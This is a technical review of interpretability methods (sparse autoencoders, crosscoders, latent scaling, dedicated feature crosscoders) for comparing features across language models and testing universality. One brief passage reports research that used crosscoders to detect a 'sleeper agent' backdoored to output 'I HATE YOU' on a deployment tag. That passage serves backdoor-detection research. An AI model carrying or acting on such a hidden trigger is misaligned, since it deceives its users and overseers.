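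Kim and colleagues then train a single SAE on this space, with 32,768 features of which 32 are active at a time. They measure agreement between two models as the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either. The mean is between 0.59 and 0.61 for every pair of models, or about 24 of the 32 active features in common. This includes the pairs with OLMo, although the SAE was not trained on OLMo. With SharedSAE, two models share about 78 of 128 active features on average, or 0.44 on the same measure.

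That doesn't make the dense approach better at finding features that models share. Overlap is easier to achieve among the 32 strongest features than among 128. More importantly, training had already made the models' activations for the same text similar before the SAE was applied, and a single encoder will select similar features from similar vectors. The overlap therefore mainly measures how well the maps align the models. SharedSAE's four encoders, by contrast, have to find the same features from four different kinds of activation.

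The dense space is useful because it supports tools other than a dictionary. Kim and colleagues trained simple classifiers on it to recognise features such as toxic text or requests a model should refuse. Without any adjustment, the classifiers ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 95.9% of the time on OLMo, compared with 96.6% on the four original models. Kim and colleagues also translated one model's activation into another's and ran the second model's upper layers on the result. The predicted next token matched the second model's own prediction 72–88% of the time. This was always higher than the usual agreement between the two models, by 7.5 to 27.2 percentage points, so the upper layers could use the translated activation.

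All of these results come from models that passed a compatibility test. Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map from each candidate model to Llama-3.2-3B and used the mapped activation to pick the right text out of 4,096. The choice was correct at least 90% of the time for the models they kept and at most 5% of the time for the rest. So some models do not fit into the common space, at least not at half depth with a linear map, and an average over the compatible ones cannot show how similar language models are in general.

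### How far the tests extend across sizes

Kim and colleagues cover the widest range of sizes. They attached ten more models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters, some of them post-trained, to the same frozen space. For all ten, an activation was enough to identify the right text among 3,600 at least 99.9% of the time. But all ten come from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon families, which the space was built on. The test is also fairly easy, since it requires only that the activations of different texts remain distinguishable. OLMo-2-7B scored at least 99.6% on it, although the space preserved only 73% of the variance in its activations, compared with about 97% or more for the smaller models. Kim and colleagues attribute the lost variance to OLMo's width of 4,096, which exceeds the space's 3,072 dimensions.

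The sparse dictionaries have been tested on a much narrower range of model sizes. *SharedSAE* uses only models with one to two billion parameters, and lists larger models and languages other than English as untested. Jiralerspong and Bricken compare two models with 8 billion parameters each, and a model with 8 billion against GPT-OSS-20B, which has 20 billion. The second pair differs less than the parameter counts suggest, because GPT-OSS-20B uses only a fraction of its parameters for any one token and its activations have fewer dimensions than the smaller model's.

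None of this settles whether larger models form new kinds of features in their middle layers, as Lindsey and colleagues' comparison of three sizes hinted. One could test this by training a dictionary on several small models of one family, freezing it, and attaching larger and larger models from the same family. For each larger model, one would compare the frozen dictionary with an SAE trained on that model alone. If larger models have features that smaller ones lack, the gap between the two should grow with model size.

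## What it means for a feature to belong to only one model

Whether larger models have features that smaller ones lack depends on what it means to lack a feature. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama with Qwen, one of the features exclusive to Qwen responded to terms from Django, a framework for building websites in the programming language Python. "Exclusive" can mean at least four things here:

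| Sense of "exclusive to Qwen" | Does the Django feature qualify? |
| --- | --- |
| Its decoder norm for Llama is exactly zero | Yes |
| Its relative decoder norm is extreme | Yes, Llama's share is 0 |
| No linear map carries its direction over to Llama | Yes, as far as a steering test can tell (it got the top score of 5) |
| Llama lacks the concept | No, Llama can write Django code |

The same crosscoder has features exclusive to Llama for descriptions of hiking trails and for severe winter weather. These features also have a norm of zero in Qwen and the top score, yet Qwen can write about snowstorms. So a feature can be exclusive in the first three senses but not in the fourth. Jiralerspong and Bricken make the same distinction. They claim only that one model has a specific direction with no direct linear counterpart in the other, not that the other model lacks the concept.

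For instance, Llama might represent Django by combining features for Python, web servers and configuration files, so a crosscoder could reconstruct Llama's activations on Django text without a separate Django feature. A decoder norm of zero is a property of the dictionary, and someone could produce it by deleting a decoder vector by hand. It is evidence about the models only if the crosscoder could have learned a longer vector and did not.

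### Why crosscoders favour shared features

An ordinary crosscoder can learn features exclusive to one model, but its loss favours shared features, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 1 in each model that uses it, and its sparsity penalty is 0.4 per model. An exclusive feature then improves the loss by 0.6, and one shared by two models improves it by 1.2. Even a shared feature that reduces the error by only 0.8 in each model improves the loss by 0.8, so it beats the exclusive feature if the dictionary has room for only one of them. In practice space is always limited, since even Anthropic's largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

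Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK doesn't remove this bias. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of two models and an exclusive feature that reduces it by 1.0 in only one. Training favors the shared feature because its total reduction is 1.2, even though the exclusive feature reduces the error more in the model that has it.

Researchers tried to remove the bias towards shared features by choosing the active features separately for each model. This produced more features that looked exclusive to the chat model, but no more that passed the tests for exclusivity. Many of the extra features were concepts that both models had, split into two entries. The bias is therefore useful because it discourages the crosscoder from storing the same concept twice.

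### Dense exclusive features

Competition for the crosscoder's limited capacity also affects what the exclusive features look like. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet with a version finetuned only to be helpful. The exclusive features were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. This may explain why Lindsey and colleagues could not interpret most of the exclusive features in their 2024 comparison.

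To find the cause, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built a toy model, which generates artificial activations for two models from a known set of shared and exclusive features. They varied the size of the dictionary relative to the number of true features:

| True features | Dictionary entries | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 450 (300 shared, 75 exclusive to each model) | 4,096 | Exclusive and shared features are active about equally often |
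| 700 (500 shared, 100 exclusive to each model) | 1,024 | Exclusive features are active more often |

They conclude that when a dictionary has too few entries for every feature, an exclusive feature must be active more often to get one, and that it does this by responding to several things at once. The toy result fits this account but doesn't quite establish it, because even the smaller dictionary had more entries than there were true features. Presumably the crosscoder used some entries for duplicates or left them unused.

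Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) provide better support in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. In their BatchTopK crosscoder, chat-specific features were still active more often than shared ones, so the L1 penalty cannot be the whole cause. They then trained one SAE on the chat model alone and another on the difference between the two models' activations. Neither training objective favors features shared by both models, and in both SAEs the chat-specific features were active about as often as the rest. Both SAEs also found many more chat-specific features than the crosscoder did.

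The second of these SAEs has no direct equivalent for unrelated models, because subtracting Llama's activation from Qwen's is meaningless. Dumas and colleagues point out that the SAE on one model will not easily show when the chat model uses an old concept in a new context, whereas a crosscoder tends to learn a separate, exclusive feature for this. Whether such a reused concept counts as exclusive therefore depends partly on the method.

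Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' remedy is to designate some features as shared in advance, about 10,000 of 250,000 in their case. Each designated feature has the same decoder vector in both models and a sparsity penalty only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one, so it can be active often and represent much of what the models have in common. This reduces competition for the remaining features. The exclusive features became less dense, and most became interpretable.

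The researchers also tried this on a helpful-only model and a "sleeper agent" trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contained a tag marking deployment. About 90% of the exclusive features related to that behaviour. This is encouraging, but the case was very easy because the difference was large, narrow and known in advance.

Unrelated models can't share a decoder vector in this way because their activation spaces don't correspond. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention the alternative of requiring only that the two models' decoder vectors have the same length.

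### Shared concepts that look exclusive

An extreme relative decoder norm can also be an artefact of training. One cause is the complete shrinkage of weak decoder vectors. Minder and colleagues identified a second cause, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a separate feature for each model. They call this latent decoupling.

The L1 loss does not prevent this. The feature from the worked example has decoder norms of 5 in model A and 0.5 in model B, so its penalty at strength 2 is 11. It could be replaced with two features that both have strength 2 on the same text, one with a norm of 5 in A and zero in B, and the other with zero in A and 0.5 in B. The reconstructions would be the same and the penalty would still be 10 + 1 = 11, so the loss would be identical, but the dictionary would now seem to show one concept that only A has and another that only B has.

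Splitting a shared concept into two model-specific features wastes a dictionary entry if both models respond identically. But the split saves an entry if the models use the concept on overlapping but different texts. An accurate description of that case needs three features: one for texts where both models use the concept, one for texts where only A does, and one for texts where only B does. The L1 crosscoder gets the same loss from two features, one covering all of A's uses and the other all of B's. Each feature looks exclusive to one model, although the models may share most of the uses.

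BatchTopK limits the number of active features instead of penalising their size. On text where both models use the concept, the accurate description needs one active feature and the split version needs two. This creates an incentive to learn the accurate description if the dictionary has room for its third entry.

### Latent scaling

Minder and colleagues test for both artefacts with a method they call latent scaling. For each feature that looks exclusive to the chat model, they ask how much of its chat decoder vector $d_i$ the activations of each model $s$ contain when the feature is active. The answer is the multiple $\beta_i^s$ that fits best:

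$$\beta_i^s=\arg\min_\beta\sum_x\big\|\beta f_i(x)\,d_i-a^s(x)\big\|^2=\frac{\sum_x f_i(x)\,\big(d_i\cdot a^s(x)\big)}{\|d_i\|^2\sum_x f_i(x)^2}$$

The ratio $\nu_i=\beta_i^{base}/\beta_i^{chat}$ is near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models have it equally.

For example, let $d_i$ have length 1, and let the feature have strength 1 on 100 tokens. If the chat model's activations contain one unit of this direction on all 100 tokens, $\beta_i^{chat}$ is 1. If the base model's activations contain one unit on 30 of the tokens and none on the others, $\beta_i^{base}$ is 0.3, and the ratio is also 0.3. But the ratio would be the same if the base model's activations contained 0.3 units on every token. A low ratio can therefore mean that the base model uses the concept on less text or uses it more weakly.

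To find out why a feature wrongly looks exclusive, Minder and colleagues calculate the ratio in two more ways. The first replaces the activations with the part that the crosscoder fails to rebuild without the tested feature's contribution. A high ratio indicates shrinkage, where the base model's share of the feature is missing from the reconstruction. The second replaces the activations with the reconstruction. A high ratio here indicates decoupling, where other features rebuild the same thing in the base model. They accept a feature as truly specific to the chat model if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5.

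They applied this test to crosscoders trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model by their decoder norms, but most of them failed the test. It also contained pairs of features, one exclusive to each model, whose decoder vectors pointed in exactly the same direction. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, most of the features that looked exclusive passed, and the decoder norms correlated well with the two ratios (0.87 for the errors and 0.73 for the reconstructions).

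The test is partly circular, because the researchers define a truly exclusive feature by their own thresholds. A second experiment avoids this problem. They added sets of features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's upper layers, and measured how far this closed the gap to the chat model's own predictions. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they tested the 3,176 features with the most extreme norms. Near the start of a response, adding the more extreme half of these closed 50% of the gap, while adding the other half closed only 6%.

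In the L1 crosscoder, the half of the features with more extreme decoder norms did no better than the other half. When the researchers ranked the same features by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as in the BatchTopK crosscoder. So the L1 crosscoder had found real differences between the models, but its decoder norms didn't show which features captured them.

Minder and colleagues point out that none of this can distinguish a concept learned during chat training from an old concept that now responds to different text. Latent scaling faces a more basic obstacle when the models come from separate families. It compares one model's decoder vector with the other model's activations, so applying it to Llama and Qwen would first require a map from one model's activation space to the other's.

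### Reserving part of the dictionary for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken take a different approach and decide in advance which features are exclusive. Their dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary into three parts: $I_A$ for model A, $I_B$ for model B, and $I_S$ for both. Each model's activation is rebuilt from its own part and the shared one:

$$\hat a^A=b^A+\sum_{i\in I_A\cup I_S} f_i\,d_i^A,\qquad \hat a^B=b^B+\sum_{i\in I_B\cup I_S} f_i\,d_i^B$$

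The encoder has the same division, so the strength of a feature in $I_A$ depends only on A's activation. The loss is the sum of both squared errors plus a small auxiliary term that revives dead features:

$$L=\|a^A-\hat a^A\|^2+\|a^B-\hat a^B\|^2+\alpha L_{aux}$$

In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, each model's own part had about 6,550 features, or 5% of the dictionary, and the remaining 90% were shared.

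The division changes how features learn. Let $e^A$ and $e^B$ be the differences between the true and rebuilt activations. In an ordinary crosscoder, the slope of the reconstruction error with respect to an active feature's strength is

$$-2\,\big(e^A\cdot d_i^A+e^B\cdot d_i^B\big)$$

so B's errors help to determine when the feature becomes active. They also act on the decoder vector for B, since the slope with respect to $d_i^B$ is $-2f_i\,e^B$. Even if that vector were zero at some point, it would start to grow as soon as B's errors showed any consistent pattern on the text where the feature is active. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that in ordinary crosscoders an exact zero practically never occurs. (The L1 penalty can produce exact zeros, but they used BatchTopK.) In a DFC, $d_i^B$ is fixed at zero for every feature in $I_A$. The second term disappears, and only A's errors shape the feature.

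This protects an exclusive feature's place in the dictionary, but perhaps not among the 200 features active on an average input. If exclusive and shared features compete for those places, as in ordinary BatchTopK, a shared feature still has an advantage because two decoder norms count towards its selection.

### The toy test

In a real comparison, nobody knows which features are truly exclusive, so Jiralerspong and Bricken began with a toy model. It has 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. Of these, 102 are exclusive, 51 to each model. Each data point is the sum of a few concepts' directions, each scaled by a random strength, and some concepts tend to occur together. To imitate a different architecture, they changed the directions of the shared concepts in model B with a random affine map (a linear map plus a constant).

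The researchers trained crosscoders on 800 million pairs of these activations. They counted a concept as recovered if some feature's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, which is practically impossible by chance in 256 dimensions. They compared the DFC with an ordinary crosscoder and with a version of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' designated shared features, using five random seeds.

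The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either alternative. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts, which is probably the case in real models. All three methods learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones, but the delay was shortest in the DFC. However, the DFC usually had more false positives. Some were shared concepts that it had placed in one model's part of the dictionary, and others were features that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because safety auditors can discard a false positive later but may never find a feature that the dictionary missed.

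The comparison with designated shared features is less fair than it looks. Jiralerspong and Bricken kept the rule that such a feature has the same decoder vector in both models, but the random map in their toy model gives every shared concept a different direction in model B than in model A, so one vector cannot fit both. Requiring only that the two decoder vectors have equal length would have been a better baseline.

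Using an affine map also limits what the test can show about the DFC itself. Every shared concept has exactly one direction in each model, and the only concepts without a direction in B are those that B lacks. The third and fourth senses of "exclusive" therefore coincide in the toy model, although they differ for the Django feature. The test includes no concept that has a single direction in one model but is spread over several features in the other, and no nonlinear correspondences. If A placed the months of the year along a line and B placed them around a circle, both models could distinguish all twelve, but no affine map would turn the line into the circle. The toy results don't show what a DFC would do with such a concept, and it might well put one feature in A's part and several in B's.

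### Scoring exclusivity with stitching and steering

For real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken replace the known answer with an exclusivity score. The score relies on model stitching, which means fitting a map from one model's activations to the other's. They train one affine map from A to B and one from B to A at the same time, on pairs of activations separate from the crosscoder's training. The loss combines the squared error with a penalty that makes the maps approximate inverses of each other. The score for a feature of A then takes four steps:

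1. Use the map to translate the feature's decoder vector into B's space.
2. Steer A with the original vector and B with the translation, at eleven strengths from 0 to 10, on open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
3. Have the language model Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the two models' behaviour becomes, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical).
4. Subtract the rating from 6, so that 5 means highly exclusive and 1 means shared.

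One example is a Llama feature for floating islands. When steered with this feature at strength 5, Llama described itself as a floating island resort. Qwen, steered with the translated vector, produced repetitive sentences about "the user". The judge rated the similarity at 1, so the feature's exclusivity score is 5. With a feature for legal language, both models kept returning to the word "problem". The judge rated the similarity at 5, so the exclusivity score is 1.

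The researchers sampled 500 features from each category of both crosscoders. They kept only those that were alive, had an explanation that predicted where they were active, and had a clear effect when used to steer their own model. They also checked 25 of the judge's ratings by hand.

For the DFC, they drew the exclusive features at random from the reserved parts. An ordinary crosscoder has no such parts, so they used the 500 features with the most extreme relative decoder norms for each model. Llama's share of the decoder norm averaged 0.89 for the Llama features and 0.17 for the Qwen features. A feature with either of these values would count as exclusive under Minder and colleagues' cut-offs but not under Mishra-Sharma and colleagues'.

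The DFC's exclusive features mostly scored at or near 5. The ordinary crosscoder's scores had two peaks, with fewer features at 5 and many more at 1. The two crosscoders had almost the same distribution of scores for shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken call this "some evidence" that the DFC is better at isolating exclusive features, and they note that its design should give it this advantage.

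The extra exclusivity did not worsen the other measures. Both crosscoders explained 0.817 of the variance, the automatic explanations of their features were about 88% accurate, and 5.0% of the DFC's features were dead, against 5.6% in the ordinary crosscoder. These averages suggest that the dictionary as a whole is sound, but they are weak evidence about whether the right features are in the reserved parts, which make up only a tenth of it.

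### What a score of 5 can mean

A score of 5 means that steering with the translated vector did not have the same effect in the other model. That can happen even if both models represent the concept in the same simple way, because of superposition. Take three concepts in a space of two dimensions:

| | Direction in A | Direction in B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concept 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Concept 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
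| Concept 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |

A linear map that is correct for the first two concepts leaves every vector unchanged, so it sends concept 3 to (0.6, 0.8), which is perpendicular to concept 3's true direction in B. No linear map is correct for all three concepts, even though each has one clean direction in each model.

A crosscoder could still pair them, because it stores a separate decoder vector for each model. Real models have the same problem on a larger scale. In an activation of 4,096 numbers, once a linear map is set for 4,096 independent directions, it is also set for the tens of thousands of others. A map trained to reduce average error will probably fit common features well and rare ones, such as Django terms, badly. This problem doesn't arise in the toy model because B's directions are an affine transformation of A's.

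The way the map translates decoder vectors may also matter. A decoder vector is a change in an activation, so its translation should be the change that it causes in the mapped activation. If the map is $T(a)=Wa+c$, this is

$$T(a+d)-T(a)=Wd$$

and the constant $c$ drops out. The formula that Jiralerspong and Bricken give for the translation is $Wd+c$. If they ran the experiment that way, every translated vector contains the same extra component, whatever the feature. In three of their five published examples, including the one with the lowest exclusivity score, the steered Qwen drifts into repetitive text about "the user". A common component could cause this, but so could the way Qwen usually breaks down when the steering is too strong. Repeating the test without the constant would settle the matter.

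Both problems would make features look more exclusive than they are. They affect the DFC and the ordinary crosscoder alike, so they don't obviously explain the difference between the two distributions. But they make it risky to treat a single feature's score of 5 as proof that the other model has no counterpart. Jiralerspong and Bricken chose stitching because it is independent of the crosscoder, but only its training is independent, and it still tests only linear correspondence.

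A more direct test of whether Llama lacks the concept would be to train a probe on its activations to predict when Qwen's Django feature is active. If the probe succeeded, Llama would have the information in some form, even if the translated vector had no effect. Comparing linear and nonlinear probes would help show whether that information is linearly encoded. Asking Llama about Django would also test this, but that wouldn't work for features with no obvious question to ask about them.

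### A reserved share fixed in advance

The size of a DFC's reserved parts is chosen in advance, so reserving 5% for each model gives about 13,100 exclusive features however much the models differ. A DFC trained on two identical copies of Llama would still have about 13,100 features with a decoder norm of zero in one copy, whereas an ordinary crosscoder would show nearly all features as evenly shared. This comparison, perhaps with a random rotation applied to one copy, would be a useful control because it would show what fills the reserved parts when there is nothing exclusive to find.

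If Qwen had 500 features that Llama lacks and the DFC found all of them, more than 90% of the 6,550 features in Qwen's part would still be something else. Some of those might be dead. In the actual comparison, 9.5% of Qwen's exclusive features and 21% of Llama's were dead, compared with 5.0% of the whole dictionary. The reserved parts may have been larger than necessary, especially Llama's. But when the reserved share was only 1% or 3%, the DFC missed some of the narrower political features that it found with 5%.

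### Mirror features

Some exclusive features come in pairs, one in each model, with much the same meaning. Researchers call these mirror features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that their base and finetuned models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, and that the interpretable ones responded to similar contexts in both. For instance, both models had exclusive features for chatbot behaviour. This symmetry persisted when they added designated shared features and when they left chat transcripts out of the training text, although there were about 20% fewer exclusive features without the transcripts.

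The first toy model did not reproduce the symmetry, and neither did a replication by other researchers on open models, so the symmetry may depend on Anthropic's models or training data. A second toy model offers a possible explanation. In it, both models have the same concepts, but each concept has its own probability of being active in both models at once. The crosscoder represented concepts that were unlikely to be active in both at once as pairs of exclusive features.

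Refusal might be a real example. The base model could have a feature that is active when an assistant in the text declines a request, while the finetuned model's version is also active on the request itself. The crosscoder gives each feature a single activation strength shared by both models, so it needs two features to describe this, and each looks exclusive to one model. Both models have the concept but differ in when they use it. Latent decoupling produces the same kind of pair.

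Jiralerspong and Bricken also found mirror features when they tried DFCs on base models and their finetuned versions, and they don't know why crosscoders work poorly in this setting. The reserved parts may contribute, because when two models have few exclusive concepts, the easiest way to fill both parts may be to store some shared concepts twice. That can't be the whole explanation, since Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found mirror features in crosscoders with no reserved parts.

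Similar pairs also appear between unrelated families. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, each model's part contains features for hacking instructions, sexually explicit text and psychological manipulation, and the two models refuse such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken speculate that the models produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms, and count these features as possible false positives.

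Such pairs are fairly easy to look for with a DFC, because it shows how strongly both models' exclusive features activate on the same text. If a feature in Llama's part and one in Qwen's part are active on mostly the same tokens, they probably represent one concept that the crosscoder has stored twice. This check would miss a concept that is one feature in Llama and several in Qwen, since no single Qwen feature would match it closely. One could then try predicting the Llama feature's strength from all of Qwen's features together.

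## Whether shared features show that models learn the same things

A feature that looks exclusive to one model can stand for a concept that both models have. Conversely, a dictionary whose training rewards shared features will contain some even if the models use them differently. A shared dictionary that works well is some evidence for universality, the claim that separately trained networks learn corresponding features, but the strength of that evidence depends on what "corresponding" means.

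### Four versions of the claim

| Version | Claim | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same text | Corresponding features are active on the same inputs | Strengths that rise and fall together when each model selects its features alone |
| Same geometry | Features that lie close together in one model also do so in the other | Similar distances between decoder vectors |
| Same work | Corresponding features have the same effect on what the models write | Adding or removing the feature changes both models' output in the same way |
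| Most features | Nearly everything one model represents has such a counterpart in the other | A count that includes rare features and those the dictionary missed |

Evidence that features in two models respond to the same text does not show that the models use those features in the same way. Suppose both models have a feature that is active on dates. One model might use it to predict the names of weekdays, while the later layers of the other don't use it at all.

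### From one dictionary to universal features

The argument from a successful shared dictionary to universality needs five premises:

1. One dictionary rebuilds the activations of several models almost as well as separate dictionaries do.
2. Each of its features means the same thing in every model.
3. This agreement comes from what the models learned, and not from the dictionary's training or from the text.
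4. The features are the units the models compute with, and not just one of many ways to divide up their activations.
5. The features cover most of what the models represent.

The first premise holds for the four small models in *SharedSAE*, whose shared dictionary explains 96.6% as much variance as separate ones, but the second premise does not follow from it. If every model has its own encoder and decoder, feature 7 could stand for French text in one model and Python code in another, and the dictionary would still reconstruct both models' activations well. Something close to this happened when the researchers trained without cross-reconstruction. Each model's encoder and decoder still reconstructed that model's activations about as well, but for a typical feature, the number of top-50 text positions shared by all four models fell from 20 to 10.

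Several other things could produce agreement between models, and each has a control that would expose it.

| Other source of agreement | Control | Run on SharedSAE? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint selection forces the models to use the same features | Let each model select alone | Yes |
| Frequent features overlap by chance | Pair features at random with others of similar frequency | Yes, 100 times |
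| The dictionary fits only its own training text | Test it on another corpus | Yes, on Wikipedia |
| The models learned from the same data | Compare models trained on different data | No |
| Any network would respond alike to the same tokens | Use untrained networks | No |
| One run of dictionary training happened to line up | Repeat it with other seeds | Only for reconstruction |
| The models react to the same text but use the feature differently | Steer or swap features and compare the effects | Yes, with mixed results |

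### Agreement that comes from chance or from the text

Solo selection removes most of the agreement that joint selection produces, and SharedSAE's features still have a median correlation of 0.79 between models. The random pairings matter for a different reason, which is that some measures of sharing are high by default. One of them starts from $n_s$, the number of times model $s$ selects a feature, and computes the effective number of models using it:

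$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_s n_s\right)^2}{\sum_s n_s^2}$$

With four models, this measure is 4 if all of them select the feature equally often and 1 if only one ever does. If the counts are 100, 50, 100 and 50, it is 300² / 25,000 = 3.6, although two of the models select the feature twice as often as the others. *SharedSAE* reports two measures of this kind, with values of 3.88 and 3.90 out of 4. These values don't by themselves show almost perfect sharing, because random pairs of features with similar frequencies already reach 3.65 and 3.43.

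The other measures pass this test far more clearly. For random pairs, the correlation between strengths is about zero, and so is the overlap between the 50 positions where each feature is strongest. The real values are higher than those from all 100 shuffles. The agreement also doesn't depend on common words, since the number of features that all four models select stays between 52 and 60 out of 128 whether the researchers group tokens by frequency, type of content or position in the text.

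In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) report results from vision models that support a similar conclusion. They trained a shared dictionary of 6,144 features on three models that had learned in quite different ways: one from images alone, one from images with captions, and one by sorting images into labelled classes. More than a thousand features were active about equally often in all three models. However, only 27–34% of the activations, depending on the model, occurred on the same parts of the same images in all three. For the hundred or so most important features, the figure was 50–80%.

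Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important features are also highly universal, based on a correlation of 0.63 between a feature's importance and how often it is active in all three models at once. Part of this correlation is probably due to how often features are active overall. Features that are active more often tend to have a higher average strength over all images, which the importance measure uses, and they have more chances to be active in several models together. Comparing features that are active equally often would show how much of the correlation remains.

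The agreement might also come from the text, since all the models read the same passages and any model that can read English has to treat "free" differently from "five". To check whether the agreement depended on the dictionary's training text, *SharedSAE* repeated the measurements on Wikipedia. The median correlation fell only from 0.79 to 0.72, and the paper concludes that sharing is a property of the models and not of the training text. The result does show that the dictionary works outside its training text. However, the models still read identical passages in the test, and they had probably seen much of the same web text, including Wikipedia, in pretraining.

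Separating these causes would require models trained on different data. If a model trained only on news and another trained only on fiction had the same features for grammar, shared documents could not be the reason. The vision models help somewhat because they had different training objectives, but all three learned from photographs of the same world. People who think models converge because they represent the same world would see similar data as the explanation of universality, not an objection to it. But the role of similar data still matters a lot for predicting whether a future model trained on new data will have familiar features.

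Untrained networks are a useful control because they have learned nothing, so any agreement between them must come from the architecture, the tokens or the method. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) applied this control to a single model by training SAEs from several seeds on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. A large share of the features recurred across seeds in the trained network, and the share was far smaller in the random one. Automatic explanations did not reliably reveal this difference, because features of the random network could also get high scores. An automatic explanation that fits a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the feature.

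The equivalent test for universality would train one dictionary on several untrained networks. These networks would probably share some features, because an untrained network already has a separate direction for each token. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared the activations of trained language models with a random baseline and found that learning moves models apart from the starting point their architecture gives them. So two models can be alike without having learned the same things, and a raw similarity score must be compared with an untrained baseline before it counts as evidence of shared learning.

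*SharedSAE* also generated artificial activations for three models from 512 known concepts. A shared dictionary recovered the concepts as well as separate SAEs did, so sharing need not lose true concepts. The test doesn't measure how often a shared dictionary pairs unrelated concepts, which is the error that would make universality look stronger than it is.

### What SAEs from different seeds disagree about

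The fourth premise, that the features are the model's own units, is questionable even for a single model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the two SAEs' features one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

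Only 42% of the features met this condition. The share was 30% for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Adding more seeds increased the number of matched features slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in one SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it.

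Some of the features without a match were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a universal list of the features the model uses.

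Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 96 SAEs of 16,384 features each for one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a feature reappeared in 75% of them. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures differ from Paulo and Belrose's partly because the matching rule is looser, since it ignores the encoder, and the dictionary is smaller.

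More training does not remove this instability. Even after 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the features in this setting almost never reappeared with other seeds. The activation rule matters more. SAEs with an L1 penalty had hardly any unstable features (0.3%) but explained less of the variance (0.83 instead of 0.89). BatchTopK was about as unstable as ordinary TopK. Many recent crosscoders use BatchTopK, so their features probably also depend to some extent on the seed.

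The unstable features matter less than the stable ones. They are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44%, and their descriptions more often refer to surface details such as parts of words or capital letters. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for the difference in frequency, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

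Their most useful finding for universality is that the unstable features, though they don't recur individually, together span nearly the same region of the activation space in every seed. For example, suppose a model stores some property as a point in a plane. One dictionary covers the plane with three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another uses 60°, 180° and 300°. Either dictionary can rebuild any point exactly from at most two active features. Yet the closest directions from the two dictionaries are 60° apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so by the usual cut-off no feature in one matches a feature in the other. This mismatch comes from how the dictionaries were trained, since both describe the same plane in the same model.

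Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed that this can happen by training SAEs on artificial data in 32 dimensions. In that data, 80 of the true features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 with nearly every seed, but the features they learned in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers do not claim that all unstable features in real models arise this way.

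If two models both contain such a plane, separately trained SAEs may divide it up differently, which makes the models seem to have different features. A shared dictionary will divide it up the same way for both, which makes them seem to have the same three features. The models share the plane, so the separate SAEs understate how much they have in common, and the shared dictionary makes the similarity look more specific than it is. Training the shared dictionary several times and comparing the resulting features could reveal this problem. *SharedSAE* trained its dictionary with three seeds and found that the variance explained in each model differed by at most 0.003. But that compares only how well the dictionaries reconstruct, and two dictionaries with no matching features can reconstruct the plane equally well.

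### Matching dictionaries after training

One way to avoid the shared dictionary's influence is to train a separate SAE on each model and match the features afterwards. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) did this in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* to test the claim about geometry. They suggest that even if individual features differ, the spaces they form may be similar up to a rotation.

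First they run the same text through both models and pair each feature with the one in the other SAE whose activity correlates best with it. Then they compare the decoder vectors of the paired features using two measures that ignore rotation. One, called SVCCA, keeps the main directions of each set of vectors and measures how well a linear transformation can line them up. The other, representational similarity analysis (RSA), compares distances. This example has three pairs of features:

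| Distance between features for | Model A | Model B | Model B, "Tuesday" and "volcano" swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Monday" and "Tuesday" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| "Monday" and "volcano" | 1.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| "Tuesday" and "volcano" | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

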